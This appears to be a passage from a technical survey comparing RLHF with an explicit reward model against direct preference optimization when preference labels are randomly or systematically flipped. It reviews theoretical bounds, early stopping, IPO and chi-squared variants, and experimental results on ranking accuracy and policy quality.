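The reward model's training must also exploit sparsity. Achieving the $k\log d/n$ error requires searching for the best fit with at most $k$ features, which is impractical when $d$ is large. Penalizing the total size of the weights is practical, but guarantees only $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. DPO's lower limit on error holds only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$. With $d = 1{,}000$, $k = 50$ and a million pairs, the impractical search guarantees an error of about 0.0003 and the practical method 0.019, while DPO's limit is 0.001. So the reward model's proven advantage requires the impractical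 search. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither method, although neural networks may favor simple solutions even without them.

Shi and colleagues' experiments suggest that explicit reward models have some advantage anyway. Starting from the same GPT-2 model, they trained reward models and DPO policies on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, labeled for either general quality or safety. The explicit rewards were more accurate than DPO's implicit ones, most clearly when there were few pairs. If flipping labels acts like losing data, the reward model's lead should widen as the flip rate rises, but they did not flip any labels to test this.

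## Whether an underfitted reward model protects the policy

With comparable networks, RLHF and DPO reach the same policy from the same flipped labels if both train until their losses stop falling. The best-known argument for a separate reward model is that in practice its training never reaches that point. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) argues that reward models underfit their labels, and that this keeps an RLHF policy near the reference policy in cases where a DPO policy would drift arbitrarily far from it.

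The earlier calculation, in which the better response wins 74% of the noisy labels, assumed enough labels on each comparison to reveal that percentage. Real datasets usually have one label per pair, or at most a few, as *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) points out. With one label, the observed win rate is always 0% or 100%, and even five independent labels would all agree 22% of the time. A single label also makes a tie look like a certain preference. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) found that the two responses have equal scores in about 17% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset. A label that names a winner in such a pair is arbitrary, but the training loss treats it like any other.

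If a preference looks certain, a wider margin always lowers the loss on the pair, which is 0.31 at a margin of 1, 0.049 at a margin of 3 and 0.00005 at a margin of 10. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the margin that minimizes the loss is the log odds of the preference, which is infinite when one response always wins. A DPO policy with an infinite implicit margin gives the losing response no probability, whatever the value of $\beta$. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* proves this for policies with a separate adjustable parameter for each response. A larger $\beta$ can only slow the approach to that solution.

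The reward model has the same loss as DPO and therefore the same infinite optimum, so the argument relies on Azar and colleagues' observation that trained reward models stay well short of infinite values. With a finite reward margin, the optimal policy gives both responses some probability, and $\beta$ determines how much. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, so they conclude that it loses this protection.

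This last premise has the weakest support. Azar and colleagues cite only one paper for the importance of regularizing the reward function, a 2017 study that trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Their own experiments compare DPO with their new method and include no reward model. Later papers repeat the claim without testing it, including *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which shares six authors with Azar and colleagues' paper, and *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2024).

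Azar and colleagues also prove that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy when the reward-model loss has a finite minimum, even if the preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Without a finite minimum, a fully trained reward model diverges just as DPO does. Their argument therefore depends on how far training goes in each pipeline.

### One mislabelled pair

In the boiling-point example, the reference policy assigns equal probability to 100 °C and 90 °C, and a single label wrongly favors 90 °C. If $\beta = 0.5$ and the developers stop training the reward model when it scores 90 °C higher by 1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference odds of 90 °C by $e^{1/0.5} \approx 7.4$. It then gives the wrong answer 7.4 times as often as the right one, whereas DPO run to convergence gives the wrong answer every time.

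But only the reward model was stopped early in this comparison. With a uniform reference policy, DPO's implicit margin is $\beta$ times the log odds of the two answers. If DPO also stops at an implicit margin of 1, with $\beta = 0.5$, the log odds are 2 and the odds are again 7.4 to 1. If the reward model instead trains to convergence, its margin is infinite, and the policy optimized against it always gives the wrong answer.

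| Odds of the wrong answer | Stopped at a margin of 1 | Trained to convergence |
|---|---|---|
| **RLHF** | 7.4 to 1 | Always wrong |
| **DPO** | 7.4 to 1 | Always wrong |

The protection in this example comes entirely from early stopping, not from the separate reward model. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can also limit overfitting in DPO.

Convergence is also slow. Under gradient descent, the margin of an isolated pair grows at a rate proportional to the pair's weight, which shrinks as the margin widens. If the features are fixed, reaching a margin of 3 takes about 8 times as long as reaching 1, and reaching 10 takes about 8,000 times as long. In one experiment, Azar and colleagues trained on three pairs for 18,000 steps with nine samples per step, so they used each pair about 54,000 times. The DPO policy became deterministic at every value of $\beta$ they tried, but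 language models are usually trained for only a few passes over their preference data.

However, a finite margin may not protect the policy much. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward margin of 1 in favor of the wrong answer makes the policy prefer it by odds of about 22,000 to 1. To keep the odds at 7.4 to 1, the reward model would have to stop at a margin of 0.2.

Underfitting does not necessarily reduce the influence of wrong labels more than that of correct ones. If the reward model learns every margin at half its size, the optimal policy is the same as with full margins and twice the $\beta$. This weakens the influence of all labels, and a developer using DPO could get the same policy by raising $\beta$ in the formula that turns rewards into a policy. A pipeline becomes less sensitive to label noise in a useful sense only if training fits the wrong labels less than the correct ones.

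### How early stopping can filter out wrong labels

Early stopping can keep a reward model from fitting mislabelled pairs when many pairs share features. Suppose 100 pairs share a feature that marks the better response, and 20 of them have flipped labels. Every pair's gradient starts with a weight of one half, so in the first step 80 pairs raise the reward for that feature and 20 lower it. The net update is in the correct direction and 60% as large as it would be with clean labels. After a few such steps, the model ranks even the 20 mislabelled pairs correctly. It gets them wrong only if training continues until the network fits them individually.

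Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, formalize this idea as a guarantee for DPO and related methods. In their setting, a model is trained to prefer one of two single-token answers to a statement. The statements form two groups with opposite correct answers. The model represents each statement as a point on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and each group clusters around its own direction, with $\gamma$ measuring how tight the clusters are. Training stops while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value, which rules out memorizing individual labels.

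If the two directions are far enough apart, the share of new statements on which the model prefers the wrong answer is, with high probability, at most

$$c\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d\,\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\Big) \quad\text{as long as}\quad \varepsilon \le \frac12 - O\!\Big(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\Big),$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $c$ is a constant. The flip rate $\varepsilon$ appears only in the condition. Up to that threshold, the same guarantee covers clean and noisy labels, and the threshold approaches one half as the dataset grows. Tight clusters are essential. With 512 dimensions, the exponential factor is 0.00004 at $\gamma = 1/2$ but 0.47 at $\gamma = 1/8$, which guarantees almost nothing.

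For loosely clustered data, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, the same factor as in the bounds by Zhou and colleagues. At a flip rate of 50%, the labels contain no information, and the expected error is one half.

Im and Li tested the predictions on Llama-3.1-8B, using statements that do or do not express a certain attitude. They flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels and trained for two epochs. Accuracy withstood higher flip rates for "willingness to make acausal trades" than for "desire to remove safety precautions". The model's average representations of the two groups of statements were 18.3 units apart for the first attitude and 5.1 for the second. Robustness also depended on the model. A smaller Llama model, which separated the groups less, was the least robust to flips for both attitudes, and an instruction-tuned one, which separated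 them more, was the most robust.

These results weaken the claim that DPO must overfit wrong labels, but they don't show that DPO handles them as well as RLHF does. Im and Li trained no explicit reward models, and they measured ranking accuracy, which is weak evidence about longer generated answers. The same reasoning should apply to an explicit reward model, because its pairs also start with a weight of one half.

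Training for too long can cause harm beyond the mislabelled pairs. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes how a policy that has overfit wrong labels may also start to rank ambiguous pairs against their labels. Those pairs then receive large updates, even though their labels are uninformative. An overfit reward model has the same problem, since it weights pairs by the same function of the margin.

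### What limits overfitting in each pipeline

Early stopping and several other features of training can limit overfitting, though they were not designed to resist label noise. If RLHF is less sensitive to that noise in practice, it may be because its usual recipe has more of these features, or stronger ones.

Training the reward model for few epochs has the effect shown in the boiling-point example, but developers do not always rely on it. Nath and colleagues add a language-modelling loss when they train their reward model, because earlier work found that this helps it generalize to unfamiliar preferences. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar technique. Such additions would be less necessary if reward models reliably underfit in a helpful way.

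A reward model with billions of parameters can memorize labels even though it outputs a single number. The layer that produces the number is small. In the model that Nath and colleagues trained, it has only 0.003% as many parameters as the layer that predicts the next token. But training normally adjusts the whole network beneath that layer too. Rewards may be easier to learn than policies for other reasons, such as the sparsity that Shi and colleagues analyze, but none of these papers isolates the effect of the output layer.

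On-policy sampling could reduce the effect of errors in the reward model. PPO samples many responses, and if the reward model overrates some and underrates others for unrelated reasons, the errors partly cancel in the policy update. They do not cancel if wrong labels have trained the reward model to overrate, say, every long answer. Part of the evidence for on-policy methods also comes from training that collects new feedback. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the success of online training to this new human or AI feedback, which improves the reward model as the policy changes. Standard PPO samples new responses but keeps the same reward model, so it does not get these corrections.

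Direct evidence on $\beta$ and early stopping in DPO comes from Huang and colleagues, who trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare the summaries with a fixed baseline. At $\beta = 0.05$, DPO's win rate was 55.8% after one epoch, 50.3% after two and 38.0% after four. In a run they evaluated every 250 steps, the win rate peaked after about half an epoch. At $\beta = 0.005$, it was 14.7% after one epoch and 0.5% after four.

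So $\beta$ matters a great deal in training runs of realistic length, even though it doesn't change the endpoint for a label that looks certain. Early stopping matters too, but one epoch was already too long at the lower $\beta$. Huang and colleagues did not flip any labels, so the decline reflects every kind of overfitting, and the share due to label errors is unknown. Nath and colleagues fairly call early stopping and lower learning rates ad hoc remedies, but stopping a reward model early is just as ad hoc.

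Many developers also use low-rank updates, which train a small set of added weights and leave the original network unchanged. This should make individual wrong labels harder to memorize. The closest evidence comes from Im and Li, who saw accuracy fall similarly when they trained a linear model on synthetic features and every weight of a language model. However, the data also differed, so this is not a test of low-rank updates.

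Developers can use most of these features in either pipeline. They can stop a reward model or a DPO policy early, train either with low-rank updates, and choose $\beta$ in both pipelines. Only the single-number output and PPO's on-policy sampling are specific to RLHF.

Even if RLHF clearly outperformed DPO on noisy labels, the reward model's underfitting might not be the reason, because a policy with too little capacity can also hurt DPO's performance. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which DPO lowers the policy's expected true reward even with unlimited preference data. In the same example, DPO succeeds if the dataset compares one pair of responses far more often than the others.

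### IPO as a reply to the argument

Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO) rather than a return to reward models. Like DPO, IPO trains directly on preference pairs, but it changes what the policy maximizes. IPO maximizes the probability of being preferred, which cannot exceed 1, whereas RLHF and DPO in effect maximize the log odds of being preferred, which have no upper limit. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) explains that DPO's unbounded implicit reward can outweigh the penalty for leaving the reference policy.

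The resulting loss for one pair is

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

IPO training moves the log odds of the chosen response a fixed distance, $1/(2\beta)$, from their value under the reference policy, and moving them further raises the loss. IPO still learns a wrong label, but $\beta$ determines how strongly. In the boiling-point example, with $\beta = 0.5$, the target shift is 1, so IPO gives the wrong answer odds of 2.7 to 1 however long it trains. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are 148 to 1.

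Random flips also have an unusually simple effect on IPO. Azar and colleagues show that its optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{p(y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a random response from the distribution that produced the dataset. Flips at rate $\varepsilon$ change $p(y)$ to $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p(y)$. The first term is the same for every response, so it cancels, and the rest amounts to dividing $\beta$ by $1-2\varepsilon$. With unlimited data, 20% flips therefore produce the same policy as clean labels with a $\beta$ that is 1.67 times as large. A developer who knew the flip rate could undo the effect by lowering $\beta$. Changing $\beta$ could not do the same for RLHF or DPO, whose margins shrink unevenly.

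The fixed target has drawbacks. It may be too small to correct the reference policy, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows. If the reference policy favors the worse response by 5 to 1, IPO reverses the ranking only when $1/(2\beta)$ exceeds $\log 5 = 1.61$, which requires $\beta$ below 0.31. IPO's loss, like DPO's, constrains only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes.

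IPO's squared loss has another drawback for noisy data. Its gradient grows in proportion to the distance from the target, so a wrong label has an especially large effect when the model confidently ranks the pair the other way. In DPO, a wrong label's weight never exceeds 1, however confident the model's opposite ranking is.

Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on problems with a few possible responses, where it stayed close to the reference policy when $\beta$ was large. Im and Li tested IPO on language models, and its accuracy fell as the flip rate rose, in broadly the same way as DPO's. Even so, IPO shows that a method can limit the influence of a wrong label without training a separate reward model.

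### When the policy exploits the reward model's errors

An explicit reward model can also overfit, and the second stage of RLHF may then amplify its errors. PPO searches for responses that score highly, including those overrated by mistake. Suppose the reward model is accurate except for one response in a thousand, which it overrates by 2. That error hardly affects its average accuracy, but the optimal policy produces the overrated responses 5% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$ and 96% of the time at $\beta = 0.2$.

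Dai and colleagues measured how reward models fail on the responses a policy produces during training. In their experiments, a "gold" reward model replaced human judgment, and the policy trained against a separate "proxy" model. They called a response supported if a model of the proxy's training data classified every token in it as possible at that point. They then compared each response with one the initial policy had written for the same prompt. The proxy's preference matched the gold model's in 75.9% of comparisons between supported responses, about as often as on ordinary test data, but in only 58.1% of comparisons between unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported responses rose as training continued.

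Wrong labels could add to the reward model errors that PPO exploits, but Dai and colleagues did not vary the flip rate, so their experiment does not show by how much. They also cite earlier work in which larger reward models and more training data reduced this kind of exploitation. That is some evidence against the idea that a reward model is safer when it fits its training labels less closely, although a larger model does not necessarily fit them more closely.

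DPO is vulnerable too, even though it doesn't search for high-scoring responses during training. Nath and colleagues point out that it can raise the probability of responses that never appeared as preferred in the data. Huang and colleagues argue that RLHF and DPO are both vulnerable because the KL penalty is too weak to keep either policy away from responses the data barely cover.

They illustrate this with four possible responses. One is common and has a true reward of 0.5. Two are rare, with true rewards of 1 and 0. The fourth also has a true reward of 0. If the dataset contains neither rare response, the labels cannot show which of the two is better, and the learned reward may be higher for the wrong one. In a version where each rare response has a 5% probability under the reference policy, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ then assigns a probability of 94% to the rare response whose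 true reward is 0. This holds for both RLHF and DPO, since they have the same optimum.

Huang and colleagues' remedy, chi-squared preference optimization, adds a penalty that rises much faster than the KL penalty as a response becomes more probable than it was under the reference policy. The method replaces $\log z$ in the DPO loss with $z + \log z$, where $z$ is the ratio of a response's new probability to its reference probability. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL penalty lets the policy multiply a response's probability by up to about 22,000, while the new penalty limits the factor to roughly 11. In the example with four responses, the worthless one now gets 26% of the probability and the common one gets 72%.

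The new formula also reduces the effect of a wrong label. For the mislabelled boiling-point pair, a margin of 1 at $\beta = 0.5$ gives odds of 2.8 to 1 instead of 7.4 to 1. The formula alone does not stop the margin from growing, so the method also clips the margin at twice the largest possible reward. If that reward is 1, training on the pair stops at odds of about 10 to 1.

In the summarization experiment, the new method's win rate at $\beta = 0.05$ was 56.5% after one epoch, about the same as DPO's, and 48.0% after four, ten points higher than DPO's. At $\beta = 0.005$, where DPO collapsed, the new method's win rate stayed between 50% and 53%. Huang and colleagues also prove guarantees for a version of RLHF that combines an explicit reward model with the chi-squared penalty, so the stronger penalty can be used in both pipelines.

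## Experiments on how well each method still ranks responses after labels are flipped

Ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which the better response gets the higher reward, is the simplest way to compare the two methods. If a separate reward model reduces the effect of wrong labels, its accuracy should fall more slowly than DPO's as the flip rate rises.

### Explicit reward models

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained explicit reward models on four public preference datasets, starting from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They flipped a random share of the training labels and conclude that performance is unaffected until the flip rate reaches 30% to 40%. On RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs from outside the training data, accuracy on chat and safety questions stayed roughly stable until the flip rate reached about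 40%. On the harder chat and reasoning questions, most of their models were too weak to show a difference.

With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, depending on the dataset and the starting model. These figures are less reassuring than they look, partly because random guessing scores 50%. If a model's peak accuracy is 70%, keeping 95% of it means scoring 66.5%, while keeping 79% means scoring about 55% and losing about three quarters of its lead over guessing. The 79% came from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of human judgments about helpful and harmless answers. Larger models may memorize more wrong labels, but size alone doesn't explain this drop, since the chat-tuned version of the same model kept 93% on the same data.

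A later experiment found larger losses, and at lower flip rates. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, trained reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with 0%, 20% and 40% of labels flipped at random. For models trained on UltraFeedback, accuracy on that dataset's own test pairs fell from 72.6% to 67.3% and then 62.6%. For models trained on Skywork-Reward, a carefully filtered dataset, accuracy on RewardBench fell from 83.9% to 69.4% and then 60.6%. Models trained on HH-RLHF lost little accuracy on RewardBench, going from 66.5% to 64.4%, but their accuracy on HH-RLHF's own test pairs dropped by eight points. So at a flip rate of 20%, explicit reward models can lose very little accuracy or a great deal, and the dataset seems to matter as much as the method.

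### Why accuracy can hold while margins shrink

Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin. Random flips at a rate below one half shrink the margins but do not change their signs, so in the simplest setting with unlimited data they would not reduce accuracy. With limited data, each ranking depends on a finite number of relevant labels, and the model gets the ranking wrong if the wrong labels happen to outnumber the correct ones.

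Suppose clean labels favor responses with a certain feature 75% of the time, and the model in effect takes a majority vote among the labels on pairs where that feature differs. The table shows how random flips change the margin and the chance of a wrong majority among 25 or 100 labels, counting a tie as half an error.

| Flip rate | Labels for the better response | Margin | 25 labels: wrong majority | 100 labels: wrong majority |
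|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 1.10 | 0.3% | under 0.001% |
| 20% | 65% | 0.62 | 6% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 60% | 0.41 | 15% | 2% |
| 40% | 55% | 0.20 | 31% | 16% |

With 100 labels, the margin shrinks by almost two thirds at a 30% flip rate, but the ranking is still right 98% of the time. Ranking accuracy then falls quickly as the flip rate rises further. This matches the curves that Shen and colleagues describe, which are flat at first and steep later. With only 25 labels, accuracy starts to fall at a much lower flip rate, which could be one reason why some datasets tolerate flips better than others.

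Shen and colleagues also observed the shrinking margins directly. As they flipped more labels, the predicted probability that the better response wins moved toward 0.5 for every dataset and model size. They summarize this with calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from actual frequencies. They enter every pair twice, once in each order, group the predictions by probability, and compare each group's average prediction with the share of cases in which the first response was better. For a model trained on UltraFeedback, the error fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% of labels flipped.

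The lower calibration error is partly an improvement, because the model had been overconfident, but it does not show that the model ranks responses better. A model that gave every response a 50% chance of winning would have zero calibration error and could not rank anything.

The loss of confidence matters because smaller margins lead to a policy that favors the better response less strongly. A ranking test cannot detect this because it gives two reward models the same score if their margins differ only in size.

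Small margins can also slow reinforcement learning. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier proofs that reinforcement learning makes little progress when rewards vary little between responses, because the objective is then almost flat. If every margin halves, the variance of the rewards falls to a quarter. Developers can compensate by multiplying the rewards by a constant, but this also enlarges the reward model's errors and cannot restore the relative sizes of margins that flips have shrunk unevenly.

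### DPO's implicit reward

Xu and colleagues, who model a separate flip probability for each example, also measured how well DPO's implicit reward ranks clean test pairs after training on flipped ones. They used a random formula to compute each pair's flip probability from features such as the responses' length and perplexity, then reversed every pair whose probability exceeded 0.8. They adjusted the formula to reach the desired flip rate. The flips are therefore systematic, since all pairs of a certain kind are reversed and the others are left unchanged.

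DPO's accuracy fell steeply in their main experiments, which used a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on UltraFeedback and on HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's data with a much wider gap between the two responses. For comparison, the table also gives the accuracy of a hypothetical model that matches DPO's accuracy without added flips, except that it reverses its ranking on exactly the kinds of pairs that the formula reverses.

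| | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HH_Golden, DPO** | 98.9 | 93.5 | 83.5 | 73.3 | 58.6 |
| **HH_Golden, flips fully learned** | 98.9 | 89.1 | 79.3 | 69.6 | 59.8 |
| **UltraFeedback, DPO** | 68.2 | 61.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 51.9 |
| **UltraFeedback, flips fully learned** | 68.2 | 64.6 | 60.9 | 57.3 | 53.6 |

DPO's accuracy stays within five points of this hypothetical model throughout. DPO probably learned the flipping rule along with the preferences, although accuracy figures alone can't prove it. An explicit reward model would probably have learned the rule too, since it would have had no correct labels on those kinds of pairs either. We can therefore infer little from the steep decline about how DPO handles random flips, and the decline isn't evidence that DPO does worse than an explicit reward model.

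The first step on UltraFeedback also changes both the share of flipped labels and the training set. Xu and colleagues trained on all 61,100 pairs for the run without added flips, but for the other runs they first removed the close calls, which left 42,400 pairs.

With Xu and colleagues' own method, flipping-aware DPO, the policy network can keep its ranking ability under these conditions. The method estimates each pair's flip probability from the responses' lengths and uses the estimate in the loss, updating the estimate and the policy in turn. At 40% flips, it still reached 98.8% accuracy on HH_Golden and 70.8% on UltraFeedback. The test suits the method because the flips follow the kind of rule it tries to estimate. The corrected loss also applies to explicit reward models. Xu and colleagues derive that version first, but their accuracy results cover only implicit rewards.

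### The missing matched comparison

Zhang and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, because they apply the same method for handling noise, collaborative reward modeling, to both explicit reward models and DPO. The method trains two models side by side, either two reward models or, for DPO, two policies. In each batch, each model selects the pairs on which its own loss is lowest, and the other model trains on them. In the runs with 40% flips, each model selected 70% of the batch. The exchange is meant to keep a model from reinforcing its own mistakes, as it might if it chose its own training data.

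For explicit rewards, the method raised average accuracy over five tests from 72.6% to 76.9% without added flips, and from 62.8% to 68.2% with 40% of labels flipped, so much of its lead under heavy noise existed before any labels were flipped. The comparison methods included three loss functions designed to make DPO resist noise, which Zhang and colleagues adapted for reward models. With 20% of labels flipped, all three had average accuracy about two points higher than the ordinary loss, but none beat it with 40% flipped.

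These baselines do not allow a matched comparison of explicit and implicit rewards. The reward models have ranking accuracies, but Zhang and colleagues scored the DPO policies only by the quality of their generated answers. They could have computed the DPO policies' accuracy on the same held-out pairs without any new training. The two kinds of model also had different learning rates and batch sizes, which is defensible because each method needs its own settings.

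Comparing results from different papers does not fill the gap. These are the accuracies on UltraFeedback from Zhang and colleagues for the explicit reward and from Xu and colleagues for the implicit ones:

| Reward | Starting model | Type of flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Llama, 3 billion parameters | Random | 67.3 | 62.6 |
| Implicit | Pythia, 1 billion | By rule | 58.6 | 51.9 |
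| Implicit | Mistral, 7 billion | By rule | 71.4 | 62.1 |
| Implicit | Llama, 8 billion | By rule | 73.9 | 65.0 |

The explicit reward model does better than the smallest DPO model and worse than the largest at both flip rates. The starting models differ too much to draw any conclusion about the methods from this comparison. The test pairs also differ. Xu and colleagues removed close calls from theirs, which makes the remaining pairs easier to rank.

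Another measure suggests an advantage for explicit rewards. A model that has resisted wrong labels should still disagree with them in its own training data. After ordinary training with 40% random flips, Zhang and colleagues found that 78% of the pairs in the highest-loss 40% for their reward model had flipped labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) modifies DPO to reduce the weight of pairs whose labels strongly contradict the implicit reward. With up to 30% random flips, this method singled out fewer than a fifth of all pairs, and at most half of those had flipped labels. A smaller selection of the most suspicious pairs should contain a higher share of flipped labels, so the implicit reward seems to separate wrong labels from correct ones less clearly. But this evidence is weak because the DPO model was half the size and was trained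 on different data with a lower flip rate.

### Ranking accuracy without added flips

More direct comparisons exist for the original, unflipped labels. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* treats weaker generalization as a tradeoff for DPO's simplicity, and Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO generalizes less well in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained explicit reward models and DPO's implicit ones from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, on each of three datasets, and tuned the learning rate and number of epochs separately for each kind.

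On test pairs from the training dataset, the explicit and implicit rewards were about equally accurate, with the explicit reward ahead in 52% of experiments. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit reward was ahead in more than 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3 points lower on average and 7 points lower at worst. The gap also appeared when only the prompts or only the responses were new. One exception was a 2-billion-parameter model trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena, which scored 60.1% on RewardBench with the implicit reward and 56.3% with the explicit reward.

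The weaker transfer made the implicit reward less useful for further training. Lin and colleagues sampled new responses from a DPO policy, used one of the two rewards to pick the best and worst for each prompt, and trained the policy further on those pairs. After two rounds, the policy's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

To find the cause, Razin and colleagues compared two reward models that use the same data, loss and starting network, and differ only in how they turn the network's output into a reward. They first showed that an implicit reward model can learn to recognize good responses even if it cannot write them, which contradicts a popular explanation for why the implicit reward is harder to learn. When the task was to recognize routes that visit every point of a graph exactly once, the implicit reward was 99.3%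 accurate, slightly better than the explicit one, although its language model produced no correct routes.

Their own explanation concerns how training on one pair changes the rewards of other responses. If only the output layer is trained, a step on the pair $(y_w, y_l)$ changes the explicit reward of another response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ in proportion to

$$\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle,$$

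where $h$ is the network's internal representation of a prompt and response. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so their rewards move together. For the implicit reward, the corresponding formula compares the responses token by token. A matching token raises the other response's reward, but a different token that would fit the same place can lower it, because the two compete for probability. Training a model to prefer "100 °C" can therefore reduce the implicit reward of "one hundred degrees".

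The effect can be extreme. Razin and colleagues trained both rewards to prefer a few phrases expressing agreement over phrases expressing disagreement, and then tested them on paraphrases. The explicit reward ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit reward ranked about 2% correctly. The differences were smaller for models trained on UltraFeedback:

| Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
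|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit reward did better on the unfamiliar subjects, so it does not generalize worse in every respect. Its ten-point deficit on familiar data may depend partly on the training settings, since Lin and colleagues found a gap of less than three points on the same dataset.

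Neither study flipped any labels, so neither shows that implicit rewards are more sensitive to wrong labels than explicit rewards are. Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards trained on the original labels ranked responses less accurately than explicit ones on UltraFeedback. Lin and colleagues found the two equally accurate on data like the training data, and implicit rewards less accurate elsewhere. Errors in the original labels could still account for part of these gaps. If they did, implicit rewards should trail most on the noisiest data. Shen and colleagues suspect that HH-RLHF has unusually noisy labels, but the implicit rewards that Lin and colleagues trained on it agreed with its test labels slightly more often than the explicit ones did, 72.3% against 71.6% on average. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because the test labels probably contain the same kinds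 of errors.

The findings suggest one way the two methods could differ in sensitivity to label noise. If DPO's implicit reward generalizes less from one wording to another, fewer correct labels inform each ranking. In the earlier example, a reward that pools 25 labels and one that pools 100 are almost equally accurate on clean data, but when 30% of labels are flipped, the first is wrong 15% of the time and the second 2%. By this reasoning, a small gap on clean labels would widen under random flips.

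Systematic errors could have the opposite effect. If someone reversed every label in the experiment with phrases of agreement, the explicit reward would presumably rank all the paraphrases wrongly, because it generalizes to new wordings as readily from wrong labels as from correct ones. The implicit reward might rank most of them correctly, because it tends to move the rewards of paraphrases in the opposite direction.

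## Experiments on the policies trained from flipped labels

Ranking tests do not measure what the trained policy writes. At least two papers have trained policies through both pipelines at the same flip rate. In both papers, DPO produced the better policy under heavy noise, but they disagree about which method the flips harmed more.

### Film reviews with 40% of labels flipped

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct comparison, although they designed it to test a correction for label noise. The task was to continue an IMDb film review so that it sounds positive. They used the first 20 tokens of real reviews as prompts, had GPT-2 Large write four continuations for each, and formed all six pairs. A sentiment classifier gave each continuation a score between 0 and 1, which served as the true reward. They dropped pairs with similar scores, which left 10,000 for training.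 The original labels also came from the classifier, so every label was correct until they reversed a random 40%.

DPO ran for 1,000 steps with 16 pairs per step. The reward model was trained for the same number of steps, and PPO then made one pass over the training data. The table gives the average true reward of the reviews that each final policy generated.

| Labels and loss | DPO | Reward model and PPO |
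|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, ordinary loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flips, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flips, label smoothing | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flips, correction for the flip rate | 0.99 | 0.94 |

With the ordinary loss, flipped labels lowered DPO's score by 0.11 and PPO's by 0.21. Both methods started from the same score, so DPO also finished with the higher one. This contradicts the claim in the survey by Xiao and colleagues that an explicit reward model smooths out wrong labels. The spread of the scores suggests that nearly every review scored close to 0 or 1, so DPO wrote a positive review about 88% of the time and PPO about 78%, a difference that a reader would easily notice.

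However, the ranking of DPO and PPO depends on when DPO training stops. DPO's average reward was 0.93 after 200 steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 from step 600 onward. At step 400, it was below PPO's only reported result. DPO's learning rate of 0.001, about 70 times the rate for the reward model and PPO, may have contributed to these swings in reward. The high rate did no visible harm with clean labels, where DPO scored 0.99 at every checkpoint.

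The standard deviations in the paper (0.32 for DPO and 0.41 for PPO) measure variation among reviews from one policy, not variation between training runs. If each average came from 500 reviews, a gap of 0.10 would be about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in sampling the reviews. But a second training run could still give a different gap, especially for a method whose score moved by 0.21 between two checkpoints.

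One pass of PPO may also have been too little training. With 40% of labels flipped, no reward margin should exceed 0.41 once the reward model has learned the true label frequencies, and small margins can slow reinforcement learning. More training might therefore have closed part of the gap, but the label smoothing result makes this explanation less convincing, for reasons given in the next part.

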